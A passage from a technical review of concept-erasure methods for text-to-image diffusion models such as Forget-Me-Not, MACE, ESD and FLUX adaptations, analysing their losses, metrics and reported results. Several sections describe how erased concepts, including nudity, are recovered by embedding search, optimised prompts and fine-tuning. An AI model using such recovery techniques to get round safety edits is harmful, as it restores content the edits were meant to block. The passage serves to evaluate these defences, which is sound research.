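| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 → 0.836 | −0.112 | 0.304 → 0.269 | −0.035 |
| Zebra | 0.972 → 0.899 | −0.073 | 0.312 → 0.310 | −0.002 |
| Google | 0.940 → 0.811 | −0.129 | 0.216 → 0.209 | −0.007 |
| Apple | 0.696 → 0.493 | −0.203 | 0.267 → 0.258 | −0.009 |
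| Horse | 0.877 → 0.808 | −0.069 | 0.275 → 0.266 | −0.009 |
| Van Gogh | 0.916 → 0.684 | −0.232 | 0.274 → 0.233 | −0.041 |

A formula makes it easier to see what a fall means. Let $\tau$ be the text encoder and $\theta$ the weights of the U-Net:

$$v^*_\theta=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tau(v))\big\|^2,\qquad \text{score}(\theta)=\cos\big(\tau(\text{name}),\,\tau(v^*_\theta)\big)$$

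Forget-Me-Not doesn't train the text encoder, so the name's embedding stays the same and only $v^*_\theta$ can change. The score therefore depends on where the minimum lies, not on how low it is. The similarity falls whether the U-Net has lost the concept of Musk or only ignores embeddings close to his name. In the first case, no embedding would reproduce his pictures well, and the best one might lie anywhere. In the second, the search would find an embedding further away that worked as well as the name used to.

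The score can't distinguish what Lu, Kriplani and colleagues call destruction-based removal from guidance-based avoidance. Avoidance is the more natural reading, because the loss trains the U-Net to give the name's keys little attention, and another embedding could escape this suppression. The minimum error would help to tell them apart, since a model that had lost the concept of Musk should reproduce pictures of him less accurately. Zhang and colleagues report only the similarities.

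The absolute values are hard to interpret too. "Apple" scores 0.696 in the unedited model, which draws apples easily, and Van Gogh scores about the same after erasure. The table also has no row for a concept that training was meant to leave unchanged. General damage to the U-Net could affect the search result, so part of each drop in score may be unrelated to the target concept.

Zhang and colleagues want the CLIP scores to fall too, but not so far that the images lose the rest of their meaning. A small fall is therefore ambiguous. The small fall in Musk's score could mean that a stranger has replaced him in every image, or that some images still show him.

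The zebra is a clearer case. Its CLIP score fell by only 0.002 after the edit. For comparison, Yi and colleagues' pictures, made from other captions, scored about 0.31 with the prompt and 0.17 without it. The score should have fallen further if the zebras had turned into plain horses. The edited model probably still drew zebras when asked, even though "zebra" counts as partly forgotten under the Memorization Score.

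In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) recovered some, but not all, of the erased concepts they tested in models edited with Forget-Me-Not. Zhang and colleagues dismiss token blacklisting because people can recover the concept afterwards, and Forget-Me-Not fails the same standard for the concepts that were recovered.

MACE has a similar weakness. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, compared eight methods of erasing nudity. Searching for a new embedding brought nudity back in 78.9 per cent of cases with MACE, the highest rate of the eight. Keeping the prompt and adding noise during sampling brought it back in only 3.3 per cent, which ties for the lowest. (The rates in the noise test are all multiples of one thirtieth, so it probably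 had only about 30 trials.) This pattern looks much more like weakened prompt grounding than removal. An optimised embedding can supply some of the concept itself, but the same search succeeded only 23.2 per cent of the time against the paper's own method, so the success rate clearly depends on the edit too.

### Further training on unrelated pictures

Li, Xiong and colleagues tested whether Forget-Me-Not's erasures persist when users later fine-tune the model on their own pictures. They erased nudity, Van Gogh's style and guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time, and then used four pictures of a particular dog to teach each edited model to draw it. They trained for 200 steps with one of three common methods: DreamBooth, LoRA or Custom Diffusion, which updates only part of the weights. The table gives the percentage of ordinary prompts that produced the erased concept and includes two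 methods without an attention loss for comparison.

| Method | Erased concept | Before (%) | After DreamBooth (%) | After LoRA (%) | After Custom Diffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | Nudity | 52 | 83 | 70 | 81 |
| Forget-Me-Not | Van Gogh | 32 | 40 | 42 | 34 |
| Forget-Me-Not | Gun | 26 | 30 | 32 | 28 |
| UCE | Nudity | 28 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| UCE | Van Gogh | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
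| UCE | Gun | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| ESD | Nudity | 44 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| ESD | Van Gogh | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| ESD | Gun | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 |

For Forget-Me-Not, only the nudity result clearly shows the erased concept returning. The rates for Van Gogh and guns are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests about 50 prompts, so a rise from 26 to 30 per cent would be about two pictures. The nudity detector also counts bare feet, armpits and bellies, and the comparison doesn't include the unedited model, so we can't tell how close the 83 per cent nudity rate is to a complete return.

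One likely cause is that fine-tuning on the dog uses the ordinary denoising loss, which Forget-Me-Not's attention loss does not include. The denoising loss rewards a model for using its captions, so it could restore attention to words in general, including words unrelated to dogs. But nudity also came back after UCE, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence on MACE comes from Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the edited model on other concepts from the same domain. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of different celebrities, which are more closely related to the erased concepts than the dog was.

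| Erased concepts | MACE, before → after (%) | UCE, before → after (%) | ESD, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | 4.2 → 39.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 14.4 → 95.0 |
| Iron Man | 10.0 → 26.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| Three objects | 4.5 → 3.3 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| Unsafe content | 27.5 → 31.9 | 64.9 → 67.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |

In Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests of MACE, the erased celebrities came back, but the rate for objects fell, and the changes for Iron Man and unsafe content are within the reported spread between runs. The researchers nevertheless describe a modest revival on all four tasks. In a smaller test with ten erased celebrities, 20 training steps were enough to start the revival.

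They suspect that MACE is less stable than UCE because it erases the concept's name by fine-tuning, whereas UCE edits the name algebraically. If so, the suppression is the part of MACE that further fine-tuning undoes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by fine-tuning a model that had been through only the refinement.

Their experiments also showed that a model can draw an erased object when prompted for something else. They erased five objects with MACE, fine-tuned the model on other objects, and prompted it for an airplane, which they had not erased. The model drew one of the erased objects instead. Models edited with UCE and ESD made the same kind of mistake on at least one task. A model could hardly draw an object it had lost, so here the edit must have disturbed the link between words and pictures but left the ability to draw the object intact.

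To explain the revival, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a linear model in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. The erased concept is a set of directions $C$, and erasure means $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ projects onto those directions. They conclude that the concept starts to return whenever the directions of the fine-tuning gradients overlap with $C$ at all. Their lower bound doesn't establish this, because it uses the smallest overlap over all directions, which is zero as soon as one direction has none. Differentiating the squared error directly gives

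$$P_C\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

This expression doesn't depend on the fine-tuning pictures. Training on any pictures would change the weights in the erased directions, because the noise has components in every direction. But non-zero weights there don't mean that the concept is back. If the new pictures contain nothing in those directions, the matrix learns to treat any component there as noise and remove it. The linear model helps explain why edited weights change during fine-tuning, but not why a particular face returns.

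*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning aimed at reactivating a concept also works on ESD and UCE. By contrast, *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* found that erased concepts did not reliably return after fine-tuning in FLUX. Its method adds a token that draws attention away from the target, and accuracy on ten erased concepts was 0.194 with a fine-tuned model, compared with 0.20 without fine-tuning. The researchers added the token to an already fine-tuned model, so the test shows that the method works on a modified model, but not that the erasure would survive later training.

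### Prompts that never use the name

If a paraphrase that describes a dog without naming it produces a dog, the model can still draw dogs. A failure doesn't show that it can't, because the model may only have lost the link from that description as well as from the word "dog".

The nudity prompts in the dog experiment are partly a test of this kind. The examples that Li, Xiong and colleagues print describe subjects such as a portrait of a young woman or a goddess posing for a painter, and none mentions nudity. Forget-Me-Not's model failed on 52 per cent of the nudity prompts before any fine-tuning, compared with 44 per cent for ESD and 28 per cent for UCE.

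*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) claims more broadly that paraphrases consistently get past earlier algebraic edits because those edits rely on the text embeddings of a few short prompts. It proposes a method, PURE, that uses the outputs of the cross-attention layers instead. In the revised version, Moon and colleagues call the method CASE and test the reasoning behind it.

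The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise each concept from six short prompts, such as "painting by Van Gogh", using either text embeddings or cross-attention outputs recorded while the model generated images. On new and more varied prompts, the classifier recognised the concept 12.0 per cent of the time from text embeddings and 65.8 per cent from cross-attention outputs. They don't report how often it also accepted prompts about other concepts, so false positives could explain some of the gap.

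MACE mostly works on varied prompts, even though it also trains on short ones. With 10,000 prompts per concept from the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, it left celebrities recognisable in 0.1 per cent of pictures, cartoon characters in 2.9 per cent, nudity in 6.0 per cent and art styles in 18.9 per cent. UCE did about as well on celebrities and characters. The claim about earlier edits fits the method CURE much better, which left the concept recognisable in between 42 and 49 per cent of pictures in every category except nudity.

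The unedited model drew the right celebrity for 68.5 per cent of the benchmark's celebrity prompts, but in *EMMA* it did so for only 7.5 per cent of long descriptions that avoided the name. Most of the benchmark's celebrity prompts must therefore contain the name, which makes them a weak test of paraphrases without it.

*EMMA* remains the better test. Given its descriptions, the model still drew nearly three in ten of the objects that MACE had erased, more than it did when given synonyms, so MACE had not removed the ability to draw at least those objects. Forget-Me-Not's result on *EMMA* can't be attributed to paraphrasing, because its model drew the objects even when the prompt named them.

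### When a weaker link is enough

Zhang and colleagues could reply that most of these tests check for more than the final version of their paper claims. If forgetting only means weakening the correlation between a concept and its usual appearance, then a model has forgotten Musk once his name no longer produces his image, even if some unusual embedding still does.

The definition is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text. Its users can't supply embeddings or retrain the weights, so what matters is how often ordinary prompts produce the concept. The company would have to repeat its checks after every update, and paraphrased prompts could still produce the concept. It would also need a version of the method that lowers the rate for prompts that name the concept, which Forget-Me-Not often fails to do without tuning.

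But a company in that position can also filter the pictures, so it has less need to edit the weights. People who download a model can change both the model and its inputs. Some will do so to recover the erased concept, and the weakened link between text and image is only a small obstacle to them. Others will change the model just to make pictures of their dog, and may undo part of the erasure without noticing.

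## Changes to the loss for many concepts and for joint-attention models

MACE's masked loss has no term for image quality, and the method damages other concepts more as it erases more targets. Tu and colleagues address both problems with a modified loss. Other researchers train on keys and values instead, use attention maps to protect or replace a concept, or lower attention only during image generation. Models such as FLUX need a further change because they have no separate cross-attention layers.

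### Grouping targets and protecting the background

Tu and colleagues keep the masked loss and add an ordinary denoising loss outside the mask. For a target $c$ with mask $M_c$, the two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|A^{c}_{t,\ell}\odot M_c\big\|_F^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(1-M_c)\odot\big(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$. In a picture of a macaw on a branch, the first term reduces attention from the bird's region to the word "macaw". The second trains the model to predict the noise on the branch correctly. Neither term specifies what should replace the bird.

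MACE trains one LoRA module per target. Tu and colleagues cluster similar targets, ask GPT-4o for a category that covers each cluster, and train one module per category. In their experiment, nine birds share a module under "bird" and 30 celebrities share one under "person".

A module that suppresses 30 people could also make the model worse at drawing people in general, so they restrict what it can change. The LoRA addition is a product $UD$, where $D$ reduces an embedding to five numbers and $U$ turns these into a change to the key or value. They choose $D$ to map the main directions of the category's embeddings to zero, then freeze it and train only $U$. If an embedding $e_p$ of "person" lies in the span of those directions, $UDe_p=0$ for any $U$. SPEED's null-space edit uses the same algebra.

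They erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content together from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tried to keep 100 other objects and 100 other celebrities. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above:

| Components | Erased targets recognised (%) | Retained concepts recognised (%) | CLIP score, everyday captions | CLIP score, categories | Size of modules (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
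| Masked attention loss and fusion | 4.36 | 60.50 | 29.39 | 24.99 | 28.5 |
| + denoising loss | 5.40 | 67.81 | 30.18 | 25.19 | 28.5 |
| + frozen $D$ | 6.04 | 72.50 | 30.63 | 25.98 | 28.5 |
| + grouping | 5.83 | 72.94 | 30.66 | 26.21 | 7.11 |

The denoising loss raises recognition of the retained concepts by seven points and lowers erasure by about one point. Freezing $D$ adds nearly five more points. Grouping cuts the modules to a quarter of their size but otherwise changes little, so most of the protection comes from the denoising loss and from freezing $D$.

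Freezing $D$ may matter more than how it is chosen. In a separate ablation, ordinary LoRA had a category score of 25.19. Freezing a random $D$ raised it to 26.08, and the carefully chosen $D$ reached 26.21. The choice helped more with retained celebrities and objects, where the chosen $D$ scored about two points higher than the random one.

On the same task, MACE kept 78.5 per cent of other celebrities and 50.6 per cent of other objects recognisable, compared with 83.4 and 65.0 per cent for the new method. Another table in the paper gives 61.5 per cent instead of 65.0, so gaps of a few points are uncertain. The damage still grows with the number of targets. Going from 10 erased objects to 20 objects and 20 celebrities reduced recognition of other objects from 92.9 to 59.1 per cent with MACE and from 93.4 to 73.9 per cent with the new method.

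In this comparison, Forget-Me-Not left the model producing mostly noise. Tu and colleagues trained with a randomly chosen target at each step, and afterwards the classifiers recognised none of the erased or retained concepts. The FID on everyday captions was 407.6, compared with about 18 for MACE. In Lu and colleagues' test, the same method had barely affected objects. The two results suggest that a loss without a quality term can easily erase too little or far too much.

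### Moving keys and values instead of the map

Despite its name, Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring doesn't train on attention maps. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, apply its losses to the concept's keys and values. Let $W_0$ be an original key or value matrix and $W$ the edited one. Let $e_c$ be the embedding of a concept token and $e_g$ that of a generic concept chosen by the user, such as "person". The two main losses are

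$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}}=\max\big(\cos(We_c,W_0e_c)-m_{\text{push}},\,0\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}}=\max\left(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\cos(We_c,W_0e_g)}{\cos(W_0e_c,W_0e_g)},\,0\right)$$

The push loss turns the concept's key and value away from their original directions until their cosine similarity to those directions falls to $m_{\text{push}}$. A lower $m_{\text{push}}$ erases the concept more strongly.

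The pull loss compares the concept's new key and value with the original ones for "person". The ratio of current to original similarity starts at 1, and the researchers set $m_{\text{pull}}$ to 0.40, so the loss is zero when training begins. It becomes active only if the concept loses more than 60 per cent of its original similarity to "person". The loss therefore limits how far the concept can drift from "person" but doesn't draw it closer than it was at the start.

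Two more terms keep the generic concept's keys and values in their original directions and preserve the model's prediction for an empty prompt at the noisiest timestep.

The push loss's effect on the attention map is hard to predict, because attention depends on the dot product of the key with the query, whereas cosine similarity ignores the key's length. A key can therefore move away from its old direction and still receive plenty of attention. However, the push loss acts directly on the values, which an attention suppression loss can leave unchanged.

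Chatthee and colleagues report that their method balances erasure and preservation better than the other methods for celebrities, artistic styles and characters or products. However, when a method needed a list of concepts to protect, they gave it only generic ones. MACE normally protects the names of particular celebrities, so this probably made it look worse at preserving those celebrities.

They also attacked the models in two ways after erasing nudity. UnlearnDiff optimises a prompt until it brings the concept back, and the other attack searches for a new embedding.

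| Method | Nudity before UnlearnDiff (%) | Nudity after UnlearnDiff (%) | Nudity after embedding search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 55 | 92 | – |
| UCE | 41 | 92 | 79 |
| ESD | 26 | 92 | 69 |
| Push–pull | 8 | 83 | 20 |
| STEREO | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The push–pull model resists the embedding search much better than UCE, although UCE also edits keys and values. But optimised prompts still bring nudity back 83 per cent of the time, so the model can still generate it. STEREO resists both attacks but changes pictures of other things far more than the push–pull model does. Its CMMD distance from the original model was 139.47, compared with 1.43 for the push–pull model.

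The push loss normally covers the concept tokens and the end token. In sample pictures, restricting it to the concept tokens left the background and pose closer to the original. Chatthee and colleagues call this promising but report no detection rates. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting the end token removed far more sexual content than rewriting the keywords, so leaving the end token out of the loss may preserve the background but weaken the erasure.

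### Using attention to protect or replace a concept

Cross-attention can also be used to limit what erasure changes. *Receler* (2023) marks the image positions where attention to the target is above a threshold, then penalises changes its eraser makes outside them. This method needs the target's map to be bright, because the map locates the target. Lee and colleagues' Concept Pinpoint Eraser protects other concepts instead of other regions. Its attention anchoring loss penalises the gated edit for changing cross-attention on a set of concepts to keep, while a separate loss erases the target.

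Wen, Zeng and Ding (2026), in *AutoAnchor*, use attention maps to choose what should replace the target. They first ask a language model to write sentences about the target, hide its name and predict substitutes. They discard likely synonyms and average the embeddings of the remaining words. Then they adjust the average, $e_a$, so that its attention maps in the original model match those of the target's embedding, $e_u$:

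$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}(e_a)=\mathbb{E}\sum_\ell\big\|A_\ell(x_t,t,e_u)-A_\ell(x_t,t,e_a)\big\|_F^2$$

The noisy pictures $x_t$ show the target. This loss would be zero if the replacement $e_a$ were the target itself, so a penalty keeps $e_a$ at least a minimum distance from $e_u$. Finally, training makes the edited model's output for the target's name match the original model's output for $e_a$.

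The reasoning is that a replacement with similar maps should fit the same place in the picture, so the model has to change less. This is nearly the opposite of suppression, because the target's name can keep its attention while the model learns to draw something else in that place.

After Wen and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse, pictures from prompts that named him had a CLIP score of 18.77, compared with 27.22 for ESD and 26.04 for CCRT, the best of the other methods. Their score is 28 per cent lower than CCRT's. The 31.04 per cent improvement they claim over the top baseline is measured against ESD. For Van Gogh's style, the gap to CCRT is less than 2 per cent.

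They also added the replacement to Forget-Me-Not:

| Target | CLIP score, target: original → with replacement | CLIP score, other concepts: original → with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | 32.45 → 31.91 | 31.78 → 34.72 |
| Van Gogh | 32.71 → 32.08 | 32.27 → 33.86 |
| Nudity | 34.29 → 33.56 | 34.35 → 34.56 |

The replacement mainly repairs damage to other concepts. The targets' scores remain high, so a model edited with Forget-Me-Not probably still draws most of them. It is also unclear how the two methods fit together, because Wen and colleagues insert their replacement where another method's loss already has one, and Forget-Me-Not's attention loss has none.

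An ablation on Van Gogh's style partly supports attention matching. Adding it to the first-stage replacement lowered the target score from 31.29 to 25.02 for ConAbl (which Lu and colleagues call AC), but raised it from 18.13 to 19.05 for CCRT.

The paper reports that unmatched replacements made erasure 0.55 per cent worse on average across seven methods, while matched ones made it 6.28 per cent better. The first average contains an error. The table lists the rise in Forget-Me-Not's score from 32.71 to 33.86 as 9.44 per cent, but it is 3.5 per cent. If the scores are right, unmatched replacements made erasure about 0.3 per cent better on average, still much less than matched ones did.

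### Lowering attention while the model draws

Stable Diffusion reproduces some of its training pictures almost exactly when given their captions. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) prevent this with GUARD, a method that lowers attention during generation. GUARD aims to stop the model from copying a particular picture, not to remove the person or object in it.

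At every denoising step, GUARD finds the highest attention weight that each token receives anywhere in the image. It flags tokens whose maximum is more than $\tau$ standard deviations above the average, then shrinks their logits before the softmax:

$$s'_j=\alpha s_j,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a logit of 5 becomes 0.5, which lowers $e^{s_j}$ from about 148 to 1.6. (A negative logit would rise towards zero, so the rule assumes that flagged tokens have positive logits.)

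As written, the formula doesn't exclude the start token. That token's huge weight would inflate both the average and the standard deviation, which may be why the researchers searched thresholds as low as 0.01 for exact copies. The rule would also flag the start token, and shrinking its logit would shift attention towards the words instead of away from them. The code may handle this token separately.

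The full method also steers the sampler away from its ordinary prediction for the prompt. If $\epsilon^{+}$ is the prediction with lowered attention, $\epsilon^{-}$ the ordinary one and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the one for an empty prompt, the sampler uses

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon^{+}-\epsilon_\varnothing)-r(\epsilon^{-}-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Zhao and colleagues measured copying with SSCD, a similarity score between the generated picture and the training picture. Template copies keep the layout of the original but vary some details.

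| Method | Exact copies, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Template copies, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Template copies, Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Block end and padding tokens | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Lower attention to flagged tokens | 0.109 | 0.530 | 0.193 |
| Full GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

The method in the second row also raises attention to the start token. It nearly eliminates exact copies without suppressing the ordinary words, which fits the evidence that the end tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain much of the prompt's meaning. Template copies depend on other tokens too, so a fixed list of positions works less well on them.

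Lowering attention to the flagged tokens reduced the CLIP score for exact copies only from 0.346 to 0.282. The new pictures therefore still showed much of what the captions described. This is a good result for preventing copies, but it shows that lowering attention can stop a model from reproducing a particular picture without erasing the concept in it.

Unlike training, this approach can choose different tokens for every prompt and include the end token without changing how the model handles other prompts. On 200 captions that the model had not memorised, Zhao and colleagues found no statistically significant change in quality. They acknowledge that, because the weights stay the same, someone with access to them can still retrieve the memorised pictures.

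*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar intervention to whole concepts. After cleaning the prompt's embeddings, it computes the total attention $G$ that each image position gives to the remaining concept tokens, then multiplies those tokens' attention weights at that position by $1-G$. In Stable Diffusion, the start token usually receives more than 0.9 of the attention, so $G$ would be below 0.1 and the weights would fall by less than a tenth. Cleaning the embeddings therefore probably causes most of the erasure, unless the method rescales the maps first.

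Lowering attention to the target's tokens also raises attention to other tokens. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) adjusts the prompt's embeddings during generation and includes a loss meant to stop the target's attention from shifting to neighbouring tokens.

### Finding the map in joint attention

A joint-attention layer puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets each token attend to all the others. If the text tokens ($T$) come before the image tokens ($I$), the attention matrix has four blocks:

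$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\begin{pmatrix}Q_T\\Q_I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}K_T\\K_I\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}A_{TT}&A_{TI}\\A_{IT}&A_{II}\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower-left block, $A_{IT}$, contains the weights that image positions give to text tokens. The column for "puppy" in this block corresponds to the word's attention map in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

*EraseAnything++* (2026) selects the token's column with $W_{\text{attn}}[:,:,idx]$. Taken literally, this includes the rows for text tokens as well as image positions. A loss on the whole column would also penalize attention from other words to "puppy", which could limit the spread of residual information.

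The softmax now covers text and image tokens together, so each row of $A_{IT}$ and $A_{II}$ combined sums to one. When an image position attends less to "puppy", some of the freed weight can go to other parts of the image. If those parts already show a puppy, suppression could make the model more likely to complete it from the image alone. This possibility follows from the formula, but the size of the effect would have to be measured.

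Text tokens in FLUX also change from layer to layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the key of "puppy" in layer $\ell$ is $W_k^{\ell}e$, with the same embedding $e$ in every layer. In FLUX it is $W_k^{\ell}h^{\ell}$, where $h^{\ell}$ depends on the other words, the noisy image and all the earlier layers. The loss therefore has to keep the attention low for a range of inputs, which also change as the model is edited. Other words and the padding can also pick up the concept from "puppy" through $A_{TT}$ or from the image through $A_{TI}$.

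This is a particular problem for algebraic edits, which require the layer's input in advance. The prompt's embeddings supply that input only at the start of the network. Some algebraic edits still run on these models, and *GEM* (2026) includes UCE in its comparison on them. It leaves out Receler and STEREO because the methods or their existing code don't work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

### EraseAnything and a version of MACE on FLUX

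Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *EraseAnything*, developed the first erasure method specifically for flow-based models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. These models predict a velocity $v$, the direction from the clean picture to the noise, instead of the noise itself. The method alternates between an erasure step and a preservation step. Ko, Kim and Lee (2026), in *MOSAIC*, follow the same recipe and write the erasure loss as

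$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}=\big\|v_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(c)-\big(v_\theta(\varnothing)-\eta\,[v_\theta(c)-v_\theta(\varnothing)]\big)\big\|^2+0.001\,\|F^{c}\|_2$$

where every $v$ also receives the noisy picture and the timestep. The first term comes from ESD and trains the model's prediction to point away from the concept. The second is the attention suppression term, with $F^c$ standing for the attention weights of the concept tokens. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes the same combination, with the attention term summed over the positions of the concept tokens.

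The preservation step trains on ordinary pictures and adds a contrastive loss that makes the target's attention features less like those of a synonym and more like those of unrelated concepts. *EraseAnything++* takes these features from the noisiest timesteps, on the assumption that meaning is clearest there, whereas MACE trains mostly at fairly low noise.

Ko and colleagues train LoRA additions only on the projections that make queries and keys from text tokens. The values stay the same, so even the ESD term can change the picture only by redirecting attention. Their results therefore give a fair idea of what attention changes alone can do in FLUX, but not of how much the suppression term contributes, because their ablations don't remove it.

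They erased 20 concepts one at a time, and a vision-language model judged whether each was still visible:

| Concepts | Erasure success (%) |
|---|---|
| Luigi, Buzz Lightyear, Homer Simpson, Sonic, Mario | 98.9–100 |
| SpongeBob, Snoopy, Stitch | 91.6–97.9 |
| Pikachu, Mickey Mouse | 78.4, 46.8 |
| Branded backpack, tank, husky, train | 72.6–88.4 |
| Baobab tree, Sphynx cat | 61.1, 54.2 |
| French bulldog, polar bear, fox, wolf | 16.3–44.7 |

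The average success rate is about 91 per cent for characters and 58 per cent for objects. The judge is told to count a concept as absent if it is ambiguous or only partly visible, so some of these successes may be incomplete. Part of the gap may come from the task itself, since a wolf can still be recognisable after a modest change that would make Luigi unrecognisable.

Ko and colleagues then prompted FLUX to draw several targets in the same picture and compared three ways of combining the modules. The EraseAnything baseline averages the modules, and the MACE baseline merges them with MACE's closed-form fusion. Their method, Mosaic, runs the original model and each edited model at the same step, finds where each edited prediction differs from the original's, and uses the edited prediction only there.

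| Targets in the picture | EraseAnything, averaged (%) | MACE fusion (%) | Mosaic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 4.0 | 29.2 | 55.2 |
| One character and one object | 2.9 | 20.9 | 34.2 |
| Three characters | 2.6 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
| Three objects | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 |

The low scores for EraseAnything are weak evidence of how well it erases a single concept, because Ko and colleagues combine the LoRA modules for different concepts by averaging each of the two thin matrices separately. With two targets, the product of the averaged matrices contains each concept's update at only a quarter of its original strength, plus unwanted products that mix the two concepts. With three targets, each update has a ninth of its original strength.

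The MACE baseline doesn't test MACE's masked suppression loss either, so these experiments don't show how well that loss would work in FLUX. The baseline only fuses modules that the researchers trained in another way, without the masked loss or the refinement of surrounding words. The fusion also fits every layer to embeddings straight from the text encoder, although later layers receive text tokens that earlier ones have changed. This mismatch could explain some of the baseline's failures.

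Mosaic avoids both problems by keeping the modules separate, but it must run several models during generation. With the settings Ko and colleagues recommend, this takes about 2.5 times the usual computation. Like GUARD, it depends on extra steps in the sampler, so people who download the model can skip them.

Chatthee and colleagues used their push–pull losses to erase Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse from FLUX. Detectors then found the target in 1 per cent of the pictures, compared with 33 per cent for UCE. ESD reached zero, but it moved pictures of other concepts about six times as far from the original model's as the push–pull losses did. The result is preliminary because it covers only three targets, and the FLUX comparison doesn't test whether an attack can bring them back.
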